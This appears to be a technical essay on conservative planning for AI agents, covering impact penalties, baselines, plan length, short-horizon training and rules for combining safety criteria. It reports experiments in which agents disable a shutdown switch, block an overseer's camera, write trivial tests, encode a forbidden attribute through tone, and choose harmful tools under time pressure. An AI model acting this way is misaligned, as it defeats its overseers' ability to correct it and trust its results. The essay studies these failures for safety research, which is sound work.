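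An exact calculation needs the reachability of every state from every other, or a trillion pairs for a million states. Attainable utility preservation (AUP), from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaces the states with a limited number of auxiliary goals. Each goal i has its own reward function, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect to collect from it after taking action a. The penalty is

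Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |,

where ∅ means doing nothing. The agent divides this by the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), multiplies it by a weight λ, and subtracts the result from its task reward. For example, suppose the butler has three auxiliary goals, boiling water, watering the plants and lighting the room, and could collect 10 points for each. If it breaks the kettle, it can no longer boil water, so the penalty is 10/30 before weighting.

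The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble what people want. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, and as few as five were enough to prevent side effects in small grid worlds. They think this works because different goals often depend on the same things, so an action that ruins one goal tends to ruin many.

AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses, which discourages the agent from collecting resources and from entering dead ends that would reduce the rewards it could still obtain. Turner and colleagues also penalized gains because an agent about to be switched off could increase its ability to pursue every auxiliary goal by disabling the switch, and a penalty on losses alone wouldn't deter it. In their test, an agent penalized only for losses disabled the switch, but an agent using full AUP did not. Some newer work, such as *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism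 through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), counts only negative changes. That makes it easier for the agent to improve things but doesn't solve the problem with the switch.

### What to compare with

Both measures need a baseline that represents an undisturbed world. The starting state is an obvious choice, but it can cause problems because the world changes by itself. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated this in a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent could reach its goal equally quickly whether or not it touched the dish. When the penalty compared the world with its starting state, the agent took the dish off the belt because the customer eating it would have been an irreversible change.

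Another option is the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. The agent then has no reason to stop the customer, but it may undo its own good work. In a second test, a vase was moving towards the end of a belt, where it would break, and the agent earned a reward for lifting it off. Since the vase breaks if the agent does nothing, an intact vase counts as a lasting deviation. The agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting.

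The stepwise inaction baseline avoids both failures by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing keeps it safe. These results are for the version of relative reachability in which slower routes to a state count for less.

| Baseline | What happened to the sushi | What happened to the vase |
|---|---|---|
| State at the start | the agent took it from the customer | it stayed safe |
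| Never having acted | the customer ate it | the agent put it back to break |
| Doing nothing for one step | the customer ate it | it stayed safe |

Stepwise comparison can miss delayed effects. In an example from Turner and colleagues, an agent will be shut down unless it disables a switch within two steps. If it does nothing at the first step, it can still disable the switch at the second, so disabling it immediately seems to gain only one step of activity. With their discount factor of 0.996, the penalty for disabling it immediately is therefore 1 instead of 250. Simulating both options with the agent doing nothing afterwards fixes this, because the comparison then includes the shutdown. An aspiration-based planner can do this easily because it already has a model.

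Doing nothing isn't always harmless, though. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving along a winding road, where letting go of the wheel would lead to a crash at any moment. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car doesn't count as damage. A better baseline would be to keep following the road, but it is hard to define such a default course for tasks in general. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) mentions a reference point that could help, the expected performance of an agent that always hands the decision to a human. (Comparing results with those of a default course is different from penalizing divergence from a default policy, which compares the probabilities of actions.)

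### A test in a larger world

These experiments used tiny grids with one possible side effect each. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used the much larger world of *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a game in which patterns of living cells grow, die and disturb each other. The agent earned points for creating or removing certain cells. Its reward did not penalize destroying green cells, which it could easily do on the way. The researchers measured side effects by comparing the final pattern of green cells with the one that would have developed without the agent.

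The experiments used only one auxiliary goal, which came from a neural network trained to compress the agent's view into a single number. The table compares AUP with an agent that had no penalty. The last column describes an agent penalized for the distance between the current state and the starting state. This penalty is closely related to terminal state distance.

| Task | Side effects with AUP | Reward with AUP | Penalty on distance from the start |
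|---|---|---|---|
| Create cells | 28% of the unpenalized agent's | higher | few side effects, less reward than AUP |
| Create cells among more green ones | 63% | lower | fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
| Remove cells | about 75% | similar | far fewer side effects, less reward |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 11% higher | usually no reward at all |

In the first three tasks, little changed without the agent, so distance from the starting state was a good measure of the damage. In the last task, the world kept changing by itself, and the agent penalized for this distance wandered erratically. A planner that uses terminal state distance would probably have similar trouble in a house full of people. AUP handled the changing world better, but still left more than a third of the side effects.

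### Ranking acceptable actions instead of subtracting a penalty

All the agents in these tests maximized a reward minus a penalty, so their designers had to decide how much disruption a unit of reward was worth. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty in each grid and kept the one that gave the best true performance. They could measure this performance, which was hidden from the agent, because they had specified in advance which behaviour was harmful. Designers of a real system would not have this information for harms they hadn't anticipated.

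Too high a weight can make the agent useless. In the 2019 grids, Turner and colleagues found that the agent never finished its task when λ was above 1. Reaching the goal ended the episode and made every auxiliary goal unreachable, so the agent would have earned 1 − λ, which is negative. In SafeLife, agents with a high weight stopped moving. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adjust the weight during use, raising it after harmful outcomes and lowering it after harmless ones. However, someone has to notice the harm, and the method allows some harm while the weight settles.

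An aspiration-based planner needs no such exchange rate. It chooses only among acceptable actions, so even a very large penalty can't make it leave the tea unmade. A disruption common to all acceptable plans, such as using the water that every cup of tea requires, doesn't affect its choice.

This arrangement can also prevent offsetting, provided the goal describes the lasting benefit. The agent in the vase test received its reward when it lifted the vase. If the user requires the vase to be whole at the end of the run, putting it back violates the aspiration, whichever baseline the safety criterion uses. If the goal only requires the agent to lift the vase, the agent can meet it whether or not it puts the vase back afterwards, and a safety criterion with a bad baseline still favours the plan that ends with a broken vase.

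However, an exchange rate also limits how much a planner will give up to reduce its impact. A maximizer with a penalty won't give up much reward for a tiny reduction in disruption, but a planner that strictly ranks acceptable actions by their disruption will give up as much as the aspiration set allows. Suppose the butler normally needs four minutes and 20 cents to make tea, with limits of ten minutes and $1. If it minimizes terminal state distance, it has a reason to use the other six minutes and 80 cents for any reduction, however small. It might send the guests away so that it can return their chairs to their exact original positions. Dima and colleagues recommend the softmin rule instead, which weakens this incentive, as it does for variance. But a butler that could lower the measure considerably by keeping the guests out would still often do so.

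The exchange rate can also make an agent give up a task that would do too much damage. The agents that stopped moving in SafeLife were useless but harmless. A planner that only ranks acceptable plans, by contrast, always carries out one of them, even if the least disruptive one would do serious damage.

A user can restore the option of refusing by adding a ceiling on disruption to the aspiration set. Unlike variance, these measures can serve as ordinary metrics. Disordering potential depends only on the state, and the AUP penalty only on the state and the action, so the planner can sum either over a run. For terminal state distance, the planner can use a metric that rises by d(s, s₀) at the last step. If no plan stays below the ceiling, the planner can report this before it starts. But a ceiling doesn't correct a bad baseline. If the user allows an average distance of 2 in the kitchen, the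 butler must still keep the guest away from the cake.

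## Avoiding extreme actions and long plans

Scoring how extreme an action is can make an aspiration-based planner behave in an extreme way, even though such a score is an obvious criterion for avoiding extreme behaviour. Members of the SatisfIA project tried two such scores on a small harvesting task. Both made the planner work at its maximum rate, although a third of that rate would have been enough.

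### Fourteen apples in a week

The planner has seven days to collect fourteen apples. Each day it can harvest up to six, eat up to six, or do neither. Both scores have the form

4 · (position − 1/2)²,

where the position runs from 0 at the bottom of some range to 1 at the top. An action therefore scores 0 in the middle of the range and 1 at either end. For the squared extremity of aspiration, the range contains all the totals that the planner can still reach after the action, and the position is that of its target. For the squared extremity of the day's change, the range contains everything the planner could do that day, from eating six apples to harvesting six, and the position is that of the action it chooses.

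Suppose the planner still needs e apples, harvests a of them today and has r days left afterwards. Since it can gain or lose up to 6r apples on those days, the two scores are

((e − a)/(6r))² and (a/6)².

On the first day, e is 14 and r is 6, so the first score is ((14 − a)/36)², which is lowest when the planner harvests six apples. On the second day the planner needs eight more, and six is again the best choice. On the third day it takes the last two, bringing the score to 0, and then it rests until the end of the week.

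The second score is lowest when the planner does nothing, so the planner puts off the work for as long as it can. After four idle days, it can still harvest 18 apples in the remaining three. A fifth idle day would leave time for only 12, so it harvests two apples on the fifth day and six on each of the last two days.

The researchers then added the two scores and reported that the planner would still harvest six apples on the first day. They compared 8² + 6² = 100 for six apples with 9² + 5² = 106 for five, but left out the scaling factors in the definitions. With those included, the first-day sum for *a* apples is ((14 − a)/36)² + (a/6)². This is 0.15 for doing nothing, 0.16 for one apple and 1.05 for six, so the planner rests on the first day.

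| What the planner minimizes each day | Apples on days 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| Extremity of aspiration | 6, 6, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Extremity of the day's change | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 6, 6 |
| Sum without the scaling factors | 6, 4, 2, 1, then one more on any later day |
| Sum as defined | 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 4, 5 (or 5, 4 at the end) |

The correct sum never reaches the maximum rate, but it still leaves nine of the fourteen apples for the last two days.

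The results also depend on the option of eating apples, which the planner never uses. This option puts "no change" in the middle of the daily range. If the planner can only harvest, the middle is three apples a day, and the same two scores produce the plans 0, 0, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3 and 3, 3, 3, 3, 2, 0, 0, neither of which is extreme. A modeller can therefore change what counts as moderate by adding an action that nobody intends the planner to take.

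### Scoring the whole plan

The researchers attribute the failure mainly to the fact that each score takes into account only one step, not later actions. We can test this by adding up each score over the whole week and finding the plan with the lowest total.

Their diagnosis is right for the day's change. Harvesting two apples a day gives a sum of 7 · (2/6)² = 0.78, compared with 2.11 for either plan that includes two days at the maximum rate. Every other plan gives a higher sum than two a day, because a sum of squares with a fixed total is lowest when all the parts are equal.

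Looking ahead does not change the result for the extremity of aspiration. Two apples a day gives a total of 0.67, while 6, 6, 2 gives 0.05, the lowest possible value. The score measures how much work remains compared with how much the planner could still do, so it is always lower when the planner gets ahead of schedule. That can be useful if the orchard might close unexpectedly, because after two days of harvesting six, the planner could lose four of the remaining five days and still finish. But the score rewards a safety margin rather than moderate actions. If we add both scores over the whole week, the best plan is a compromise: 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1.

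Even the successful whole-week score considers only the number of apples, so it rates a planner that fells a tree to get two apples as no less moderate than one that picks them. The middle of a range can also be the most dangerous part. For example, a car that can pass an obstacle on the left or the right would hit it by steering between the two routes.

Strictly minimizing this score also leaves the planner no freedom. Of the 965,644 ways to end the week with exactly fourteen apples, counting those in which the planner eats some on the way, only one minimizes the score. Under the softmin rule that Dima and colleagues recommend instead, with β = 1, a planner sampling whole plans would be only 3.8 times as likely to choose two apples a day as 6, 6, 2. Sampling uniformly would be worse still, because 75% of the possible plans include at least one day of harvesting or eating six apples.

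### Why a short plan might be safer

A planner can also prefer plans that finish soon, because each further step is another chance for something to go wrong. If a robot has a 1% chance of falling off its ladder each working day, the probability of at least one fall is 3.0% over three days and 6.8% over seven. A short plan also leaves less time to gather resources and use them, so the planner has less reason to acquire them.

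Short plans are also easier for people to review. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, point out that a longer task gives an agent more possible courses of action, more opportunities to tamper with the tools people use to oversee it, and more ways to reach unfamiliar situations.

These advantages weaken if finishing sooner means working harder. The planner needs at least three days to collect fourteen apples, and if it finishes in three, it has to harvest at least five on its busiest day. The table shows how the options change with the deadline. The last column gives the share of plans in which the planner harvests or eats six apples on at least one day.

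| Days allowed | Plans that yield exactly fourteen apples | Most even plan | Share with a day at the maximum rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 5, 5, 4 | 80% |
| 4 | 286 | 4, 4, 3, 3 | 71% |
| 5 | 4,670 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 | 71% |
| 6 | 68,718 | 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 73% |
| 7 | 965,644 | 2 every day | 75% |

A tight deadline pushes the target towards the edge of the feasible set. Fourteen apples are a third of what the planner can harvest in seven days but 78% of what it can harvest in three, so it has far fewer plans to choose from when it applies the other safety criteria.

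Which plan is safer depends on how the risk grows with the pace. If every working day is equally risky, the planner should finish in three days. If each day's risk rises with the square of that day's harvest, because hurrying makes falls more likely, the most even three-day plan is more than twice as risky as picking two apples a day. A fixed rule favouring short plans would choose the riskier plan in the second case.

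### How to count length

The simplest way to limit a plan's length is to add a metric that rises by 1 at every step and give it an upper limit in the aspiration set. Dima and colleagues' planner needs no changes for this, because its totals are already sums over steps. The limit on the butler's time in *SatisfIA* works the same way, with minutes instead of steps.

This limit, like any limit on an expected total, constrains only the average. If long runs are dangerous, the user can limit their probability with an event metric, or end every run in the model at the deadline, as the apple task does after seven days. As the planner narrows its target, it can also add a lower limit on the average, and may then have to take longer than it needs.

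The planner can also use length as a safety criterion and favour shorter plans with the softmin rule. This gives it a reason to save steps even when it has plenty of time. Each step saved multiplies a plan's odds of being chosen by exp(β), so with β = 1, a butler deciding whether to turn off the gas would skip that step 73% of the time. Under a length score, checking the gas, asking the user a question and wiping the counter all count against a plan.

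The designer also has to decide how to measure a plan's length. The plan 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 6, 6 takes a week but involves only three days of work. Working days matter more for the risk of a fall, while elapsed time matters more for what a planner could accumulate in the background. Fast software may be able to take thousands of actions in ten minutes, so a limit in minutes is a poor measure of how much the planner can do.

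Steps have no natural size. In Farquhar and colleagues' definition, a step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response that it could react to. They warn that a single step with large effects can be very hard to evaluate, and recommend making each step as large as people can still judge accurately. Counting only the planner's own steps also leaves out delegated work, because hiring someone to collect apples is one step for the planner, whatever the other person then does.

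### Experiments with short horizons

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a related safety measure that limits how far ahead an agent's training rewards it for planning, but not how long it may act. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to take actions that lead to later rewards. In their method, the agent learns only from the immediate reward and from an overseer's judgement of whether the action looks useful for the future. The overseer judges the action without seeing what it leads to.

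One test used a small grid with two blocks and a hole. The agent earned 1 point for pushing a block into the hole, and a camera ended the run when it detected this. An agent that first blocked the camera's view could score with both blocks. The agent lost 0.01 points per step to encourage it to finish quickly. Agents trained with a long planning horizon still blocked the camera, which is not surprising because the second block was worth as much as 100 steps. Agents trained to look only one step ahead pushed in one block, as intended.

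An agent with a short horizon needs good guidance to make up for its limited foresight. When the researchers added noise to the overseer's judgements, agents needed a longer horizon to complete the task. Even with a lot of noise, though, there was a horizon long enough for the task but too short for the trick. The apple planner had a similar problem because it minimized a one-step score that contained no information about what a sensible week looks like.

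The tests with language models show that short runs can go wrong too. In one two-step run, a model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. With ordinary training, it learned to write very simple tests that almost any program would pass. In another, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. It learned to convey the nationality through a more favourable or more sceptical tone. The new method prevented both behaviours. Limiting the number of steps would not have helped, because neither task could be any shorter.

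Farquhar and colleagues expect short-sighted training to miss some excellent strategies that people wouldn't recognize as good in advance, and they do not recommend it for the systems of early 2025. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists limited planning horizons as a possible defence against agents that exploit flaws in their goals, but calls for more experiments to find out whether the drawbacks are acceptable.

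An aspiration-based planner can't adopt a one-step horizon, because it has to look ahead to the end of the run to keep its target reachable. The closest equivalent, which nobody has tested, would be to split a long task into short runs and have a person approve the aspiration set for each one. The planner would have no reason to prepare for later runs, provided it doesn't plan across them.

### What deadlines do to current agents

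Studies of language-model agents give evidence for and against short runs. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) extended travel-planning tasks from the usual 10 to 20 steps to more than 50, with no corrections along the way. All the models they tested then satisfied fewer constraints. Compliance fell more for explicit demands, such as a budget, than for common-sense requirements.

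Too little time can also cause violations. Jiang and Tang list strict time limits and step budgets among the pressures that can lead an agent to skip safety checks. In one of their cases, an agent had to reach Tokyo by 9:00 without flying. The fastest train would arrive five hours late, so the agent booked a flight as an exception. When the request did not stress urgency, the agent declined the task. Across their main tests, which set users' goals against safety rules, GPT-4o's compliance with the rules fell from 71% under low pressure to 55% under high pressure, while its success rate rose from 61% to 69%. These tests combined several kinds of pressure, so they don't isolate the effect of a deadline.

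*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) tested six kinds of pressure on agents, including time pressure. The agents could finish each task with a safe tool or a harmful one, but the safe tool kept returning errors, and the instructions warned against the harmful one. All six kinds of pressure made agents choose the harmful tool more often. The models in both studies are more than a year old, and newer ones may resist pressure better.

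On the trip to Tokyo, an aspiration-based planner whose aspiration set ruled out flying and required arrival by 9:00 would find before leaving that no policy meets both limits. But nothing similar stops it from skipping a check that no metric records. A tight deadline may leave room only for plans without the check, and a preference for short plans favours those plans even when there is time to spare. The user can make a known check compulsory with an event metric. For checks that nobody thought to list, a generous upper limit on length is safer than a length score, because a planner within the limit gains nothing by leaving out another step.

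## Combining several criteria into one choice

A planner that rates each plan for disruption, variance and length needs a rule to combine the three ratings into one choice. Suppose the butler has to make tea in a kitchen full of guests, and four plans meet the user's limits. The designer has scaled each loss so that 0 is the best conceivable value and 1 the worst.

| Plan | Disruption | Unpredictability | Length |
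|---|---|---|---|
| Send the guests out | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Ask the guests to make room | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Squeeze past the guests | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Wait for a quiet moment | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.95 |

The next table applies five rules to these numbers. All weights are equal, and rules that need an order put disruption first and length last. The last column shows the results if the designer assumes worst cases twice as bad for unpredictability and length, which halves those two losses.

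| Rule | What the designer supplies | Choice | Choice after halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | a common scale, weights | send out | wait |
| Constant elasticity, ρ = −1 | a common scale, weights, ρ | ask | wait |
| Worst loss only | a common scale | ask | squeeze past |
| Successive filtering | an order, a cut-off | wait | wait |
| Strict priority | an order | squeeze past | squeeze past |

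### Weighted sums and limits on trade-offs

Under the weighted sum, the planner sends the guests out because that plan's speed and steadiness make up for a large disruption. After the halving, the planner waits instead, although nothing in the kitchen has changed. According to *LPPG-RL* (2025), a paper on learning with ranked objectives, weighted sums require a lot of domain knowledge and tuning.

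Some plans never have the lowest weighted sum, whatever the weights. For example, choosing at random between sending the guests out (55% of the time), squeezing past them (25%) and waiting (20%) gives lower average losses on all three criteria than asking them to make room. So for any weights, at least one of those three plans has a lower weighted sum than asking.

The SatisfIA project suggests limiting trade-offs with a constant-elasticity function, which comes from economics:

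L = 1 − ( Σ bᵢ(1 − Lᵢ)^ρ )^(1/ρ),

where the Lᵢ are the separate losses and the weights bᵢ add up to 1. With ρ = 1 this is the weighted sum. As ρ falls, a low loss on one criterion makes up for less and less of a high loss on another, and in the limit only the largest loss counts. With ρ = −1, sending the guests out has a combined loss of 0.58 and asking them to make room has 0.45. If the first plan became slightly more disruptive, its length would have to improve by about 23 times as much to compensate. The choice switches from one plan to the other near ρ = −0.1, and the designer has no obvious way to tell which side of that value is right.

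Comparing plans only by their worst loss avoids choosing ρ but ignores the other losses. It ranks a plan with losses of 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50 above one with losses of 0.51, 0 and 0. The leximin order, defined in *Leximin Approximation* (2023), compares the second-worst losses if the worst are equal, and so on, but it would rank these two plans the same way because their worst losses differ.

With many criteria, every action is likely to be bad on at least one, so an agent that judges each action only by its worst score does nothing, because doing nothing scores better than any action. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas call this "decision paralysis" in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*. They suggest that the agent ask a person for help when its rule vetoes the plan a weighted sum would have chosen and no other usable plan is left. An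 aspiration-based planner usually can't stall this way, because doing nothing doesn't complete its task.

### Filtering and strict priority

The SatisfIA project also proposes successive filtering. The planner keeps the actions whose first loss is in the lowest tenth of the available range, filters these by the second loss, and so on, then uses the last loss to choose among those that remain. In the kitchen example, disruption ranges from 0.10 to 0.80, so the cut-off is 0.17 and only squeezing past and waiting remain. Unpredictability then rules out squeezing past. Only waiting is left, so length doesn't affect the choice, which is a drawback because waiting is the longest plan.

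Filtering doesn't depend on units, but it does depend on which other plans are available. If the butler can't send the guests out, the highest disruption is 0.50 and the cut-off falls to 0.14. This excludes waiting, so the butler squeezes past. Removing a plan that the rule would never choose therefore changes its choice between two others.

A fixed tolerance avoids this problem. The planning algorithm in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) keeps every action whose expected cost is within ε of the lowest, then compares those actions on the next objective. With ε = 0.07, the butler waits whether or not it could send the guests out. But the designer has to choose ε in the units of each loss. The planner can also lose up to ε on the first objective at every step, so over ten steps the result can be 10ε worse than necessary.

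With no tolerance, the rule becomes strict priority, or lexicographic order. The planner chooses between two plans by the first criterion on which they differ, however small the difference. The butler squeezes past the guests because this causes 0.05 less disruption than waiting, even though it adds 0.60 in unpredictability. If the first loss is a finely graded estimate, exact ties are rare and the later criteria almost never affect the choice.

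Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, examine when such an order is justified. Standard utility theory assumes continuity: if one outcome is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some lottery between the first and third is as good as the second. Continuity fails when an outcome is so bad that any chance of it, however small, makes a gamble worse than every safe option. No lottery involving this outcome can match a safe option, so a single number can't represent the preferences. Two numbers can represent them if the probability of staying safe is compared first and ordinary reward second.

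This order suits a planner that has some completely safe options. But in a real kitchen, every plan carries some risk of fire. A butler that follows this order would choose between plans based on one-in-a-billion differences in that risk, which its model can't estimate reliably.

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) applies a priority order to training language models. For each answer the model writes, the method finds the most important objective on which the answer falls short and uses a specialist model for that objective to correct it. If the correction conflicts with the specialist for a more important objective, the method adjusts the correction.

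### Priority through large weights

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses priorities to make an agent corrigible, meaning that people can correct it or shut it down. The agent has five scores, in descending order of importance: deference to a human, keeping the off switch working, truthfulness, low impact and success at the task. Nayebi calls the combination lexicographic, but the agent maximizes a weighted sum,

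α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅,

with weights that decrease from α₁ to α₅ and satisfy

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅,  α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅,  α₄ > 2Bα₅/c.

B is the largest possible absolute value of the task score, and c is the smallest impact penalty that must outweigh the task. For example, if B = 1 and c = 0.1, the weights 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 are sufficient. A lie changes the truthfulness score from 1 to −1, which lowers the total by 44 points, while low impact and the task together can add back at most 23. But an impact penalty of 0.05 lowers the total by only 1.05 points, and the task can add 2. The weights therefore put low impact ahead of the task only when the impact penalty is large enough.

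Nayebi proves that the agent behaves exactly as intended in a single round if its scores and planning are perfect. If they aren't, the probability that it acts without approval, lies or has a harmful impact is at most

(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) · ε,

where ε combines the errors in planning and in the learned scores, and the Δs are safety margins that depend on the gaps between the weights. In the example the margins are 1, 21 and 0.1, so an ε of 0.01 allows a failure probability of up to 11%.

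The guarantee for several rounds requires each margin to exceed 2B_max·γ/(1 − γ), where B_max is the sum of the first four weights and Bα₅, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much the next round counts relative to the current one. The third margin is always smaller than α₄ and B_max is always larger than 4α₄, so the condition can hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is below 1, which means γ < 1/9. Agents that plan ahead usually fail this condition because their discount factors are close to 1, such as the 0.996 in Turner and colleagues' experiments. Nayebi proposes larger gaps between the weights when γ is close to 1, but these can't satisfy the condition because B_max grows with the weights.

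Nayebi's agent also puts the task last, whereas an aspiration-based planner puts it first.

### Thresholds and soft maximin

Later criteria can have more influence if earlier ones stop counting once they are good enough. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) replaces the expected reward Qᵢ for each objective with min(τᵢ, Qᵢ), then compares the objectives in strict order of priority. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the user doesn't care about improvement beyond the threshold τᵢ.

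If the butler accepts disruption and unpredictability of up to 0.50 each, asking and waiting both pass, and it asks because asking is shorter. If the disruption threshold is 0.20 instead, it waits. A threshold works like a one-sided aspiration for a safety criterion, and it is just as hard to set.

Smith and colleagues tried to avoid thresholds with a smooth function that penalizes losses much more than it rewards gains. Their best version, called SFELLA, adds up

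f(x) = ln(x + 1) for x > 0, and f(x) = 1 − exp(−x) otherwise,

over all objectives. A gain of 3 contributes about 1.4, while a loss of 3 subtracts about 19. They compared it with a thresholded method in four small grid worlds, each with one reward for the task and another for avoiding side effects. Both methods eventually learned the tasks about equally well, so the comparison concerns mistakes made while learning. In a world where dropped bottles break, SFELLA scored 5.57 against 2.55 for the thresholded method. In the other three worlds the scores were close.

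They then rescaled each reward. In the world with breakable bottles, multiplying the task reward by 100 hardly affected SFELLA, which still scored 5.38. When they multiplied the side-effect reward by 100 instead, SFELLA's score fell to −4.33, below the thresholded method's −0.21. The smooth function doesn't require a threshold, but the rewards must still be suitably scaled.

### The softmin rule and its temperature

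All the rules so far can produce a combined loss or a final ranking, and a planner could simply take the best option. The softmin rule, which Dima and colleagues recommend instead, can also use several losses at once. It then draws actions with probability proportional to

exp( −β(α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + …) ),

where the g's are the safety losses and the α's their weights. The temperature is 1/β, so a higher temperature makes the draw more even. The rule accepts any combined loss in place of the weighted sum. The table uses the average of the three losses in the kitchen.

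| Plan | Average loss | β = 1 | β = 8.6 | β = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the guests out | 0.30 | 29% | 61% | 98% |
| Ask the guests to make room | 0.45 | 25% | 17% | 1% |
| Wait for a quiet moment | 0.47 | 24% | 15% | 0.7% |
| Squeeze past the guests | 0.53 | 23% | 8% | 0.1% |

Since the right β depends on the scale of the losses, the SatisfIA project suggests setting it automatically:

β = η / (highest loss − lowest loss).

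The most likely action is then always exp(η) times as likely as the least likely one. With η = 2 this ratio is 7.4, which gives the 8.6 in the table. Multiplying every loss by the same number no longer changes the probabilities.

The fixed odds also don't reflect how large the differences in loss are. If the four losses ranged only from 0.300 to 0.301, the butler would still favour the best plan over the worst by 7.4 to 1. A very bad option causes a more serious problem. If a fifth plan would set the kitchen on fire and has a loss of 1, the butler chooses it 4.6% of the time with η = 2, compared with 0.15% if β stays at 8.6. Raising η to 14 makes the fire less likely than one in a million, but the butler then sends the guests out 91% of the time. It is better to exclude known disasters before the draw, with an event limit or a filter, and use a moderate η for the remaining plans.

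The odds also apply only to single actions, so with η = 2, eight plans that share the highest loss are together more likely to be drawn than the single best plan. In Dima and colleagues' planner, the rule only draws candidates, and the correction that keeps the expected total on target can change the odds considerably.

The SatisfIA project recommends choosing with some randomness even after filtering, because the list of criteria may be incomplete, and the combined loss would then be another misspecified objective.

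### Superiorization

Superiorization is a mathematical method for reducing a function without fully minimizing it. It starts with an algorithm that looks for any point satisfying a set of constraints, and adds small steps that reduce the function along the way. Censor (2022), in *Superiorization*, describes satisfying the constraints as the main task and reducing the function as secondary. *Weak and Strong Superiorization* (2014) places the method between searching for a feasible point and constrained minimization.

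Barshad, Censor and colleagues (2025), in *A necessary condition for the guarantee of the superiorization method*, set out the basic version, which repeats two moves:

1. Take one or more small steps in a direction that lowers the second function.
2. Apply the original algorithm, for example by moving to the nearest point that satisfies a constraint.

The step sizes must add up to a finite number. For example, suppose the shopper again wants 5 to 6 apples for €2 to €4 and the search starts at 8 apples for €8. The original algorithm stops at the nearest acceptable point, 6 apples for €4. The superiorized version also tries to lower the cost, in steps of €1, 50 cents, 25 cents and so on. The first step, to €7, makes no difference because the return to the acceptable range brings the cost to €4 anyway. The later steps lower the cost from €4 towards €3, which is cheaper than the original algorithm's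 result but still above the minimum of €2.

The method guarantees that the search still converges to a feasible point if the original algorithm is *bounded perturbation resilient*, meaning that disturbances with a finite total size don't prevent it from converging. It doesn't guarantee a lower value of the second function, because the moves that restore feasibility can undo the reductions. Barshad and colleagues report that the method works in many applications, including image reconstruction, but also cite examples in which it fails.

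In *A new theorem of alternatives leading to sufficient conditions*, Barshad and Censor (2025) prove part of the missing guarantee. They compare the original and superiorized searches when both start from the same point. If both converge and the superiorized search ends with a higher value of the second function, the distance between them must shrink at every step after some step. So if both converge and the distance keeps failing to shrink, the superiorized result is at least as good on the second function. In the shopping example, the distance grows from 0 towards €1, so the condition holds. But in general, nobody can check this condition while the algorithm is running.

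*Linear Superiorization for Infeasible Linear Programming* (2016) justifies the method by arguing that if people have limited confidence in the second function, they have little reason to look for its exact minimum. The same argument applies to safety criteria. But with superiorization, the search can still reach the exact minimum. With steps four times as large, the shopper's search ends at €2. Barshad and colleagues report cases in which the method reached lower values than an exact minimization algorithm.

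An aspiration-based planner could use superiorization on occupancy measures, since the user's limits and the equations that define occupancy measures are all linear. The designer would then control how strongly a safety criterion influences the choice through the step sizes instead of a temperature. This would produce a single policy, so any randomness would have to come from the policy itself.

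## Judging whether optimization has come back

A planner that always takes the acceptable policy with the lowest safety loss is solving a constrained optimization problem:

minimize L(π) over all policies π whose expected total lies in the aspiration set.

Minimizing a safety loss L within the user's limits is a constrained MDP with L in place of the task score. The limits keep the planner from pushing the amount of tea to an extreme, but it can still push L as low as they allow. If L adds up over steps, at least one optimal solution is a corner of the polytope of occupancy measures that meet the limits. The planner then needs to randomize in at most one state for each binding limit and can act deterministically in the rest.

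### Errors in a score the planner minimizes

How much harm this does depends on the errors in L. Suppose there are 1,000 acceptable plans, their true disruption follows a normal distribution, and the score adds an independent error with the same spread. The plan with the lowest score then appears 4.6 standard deviations less disruptive than average, but on average it is only 2.3 less disruptive. Half of the apparent safety is error, yet the planner still does much better than if it chose uniformly at random. Strict minimization becomes dangerous when the score leaves out one plan's damage entirely and so ranks that plan far below the others, because the planner then picks it every time. Disordering potential has this kind of gap, since it gives a burned-down kitchen the best possible rating.

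Even a correctly defined score has errors if the planner has to learn it. Maier and colleagues point out that a trained model differs from the ideal one because its form is limited, its data are finite and its training stops short of the optimum. Their argument covers machine learning in general, so it also applies to a learned default policy or auxiliary goal.

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed penalizing an AI for any difference between the world with it and the world without it. A commenter on his *The mathematics of reduced impact* objected that giving an AI a huge penalty to minimize is likely to make it exert a great deal of power. In the commenter's example, an AI's answer to a question makes someone sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI then destroys Florida itself, imitating the hurricane as closely as it can.

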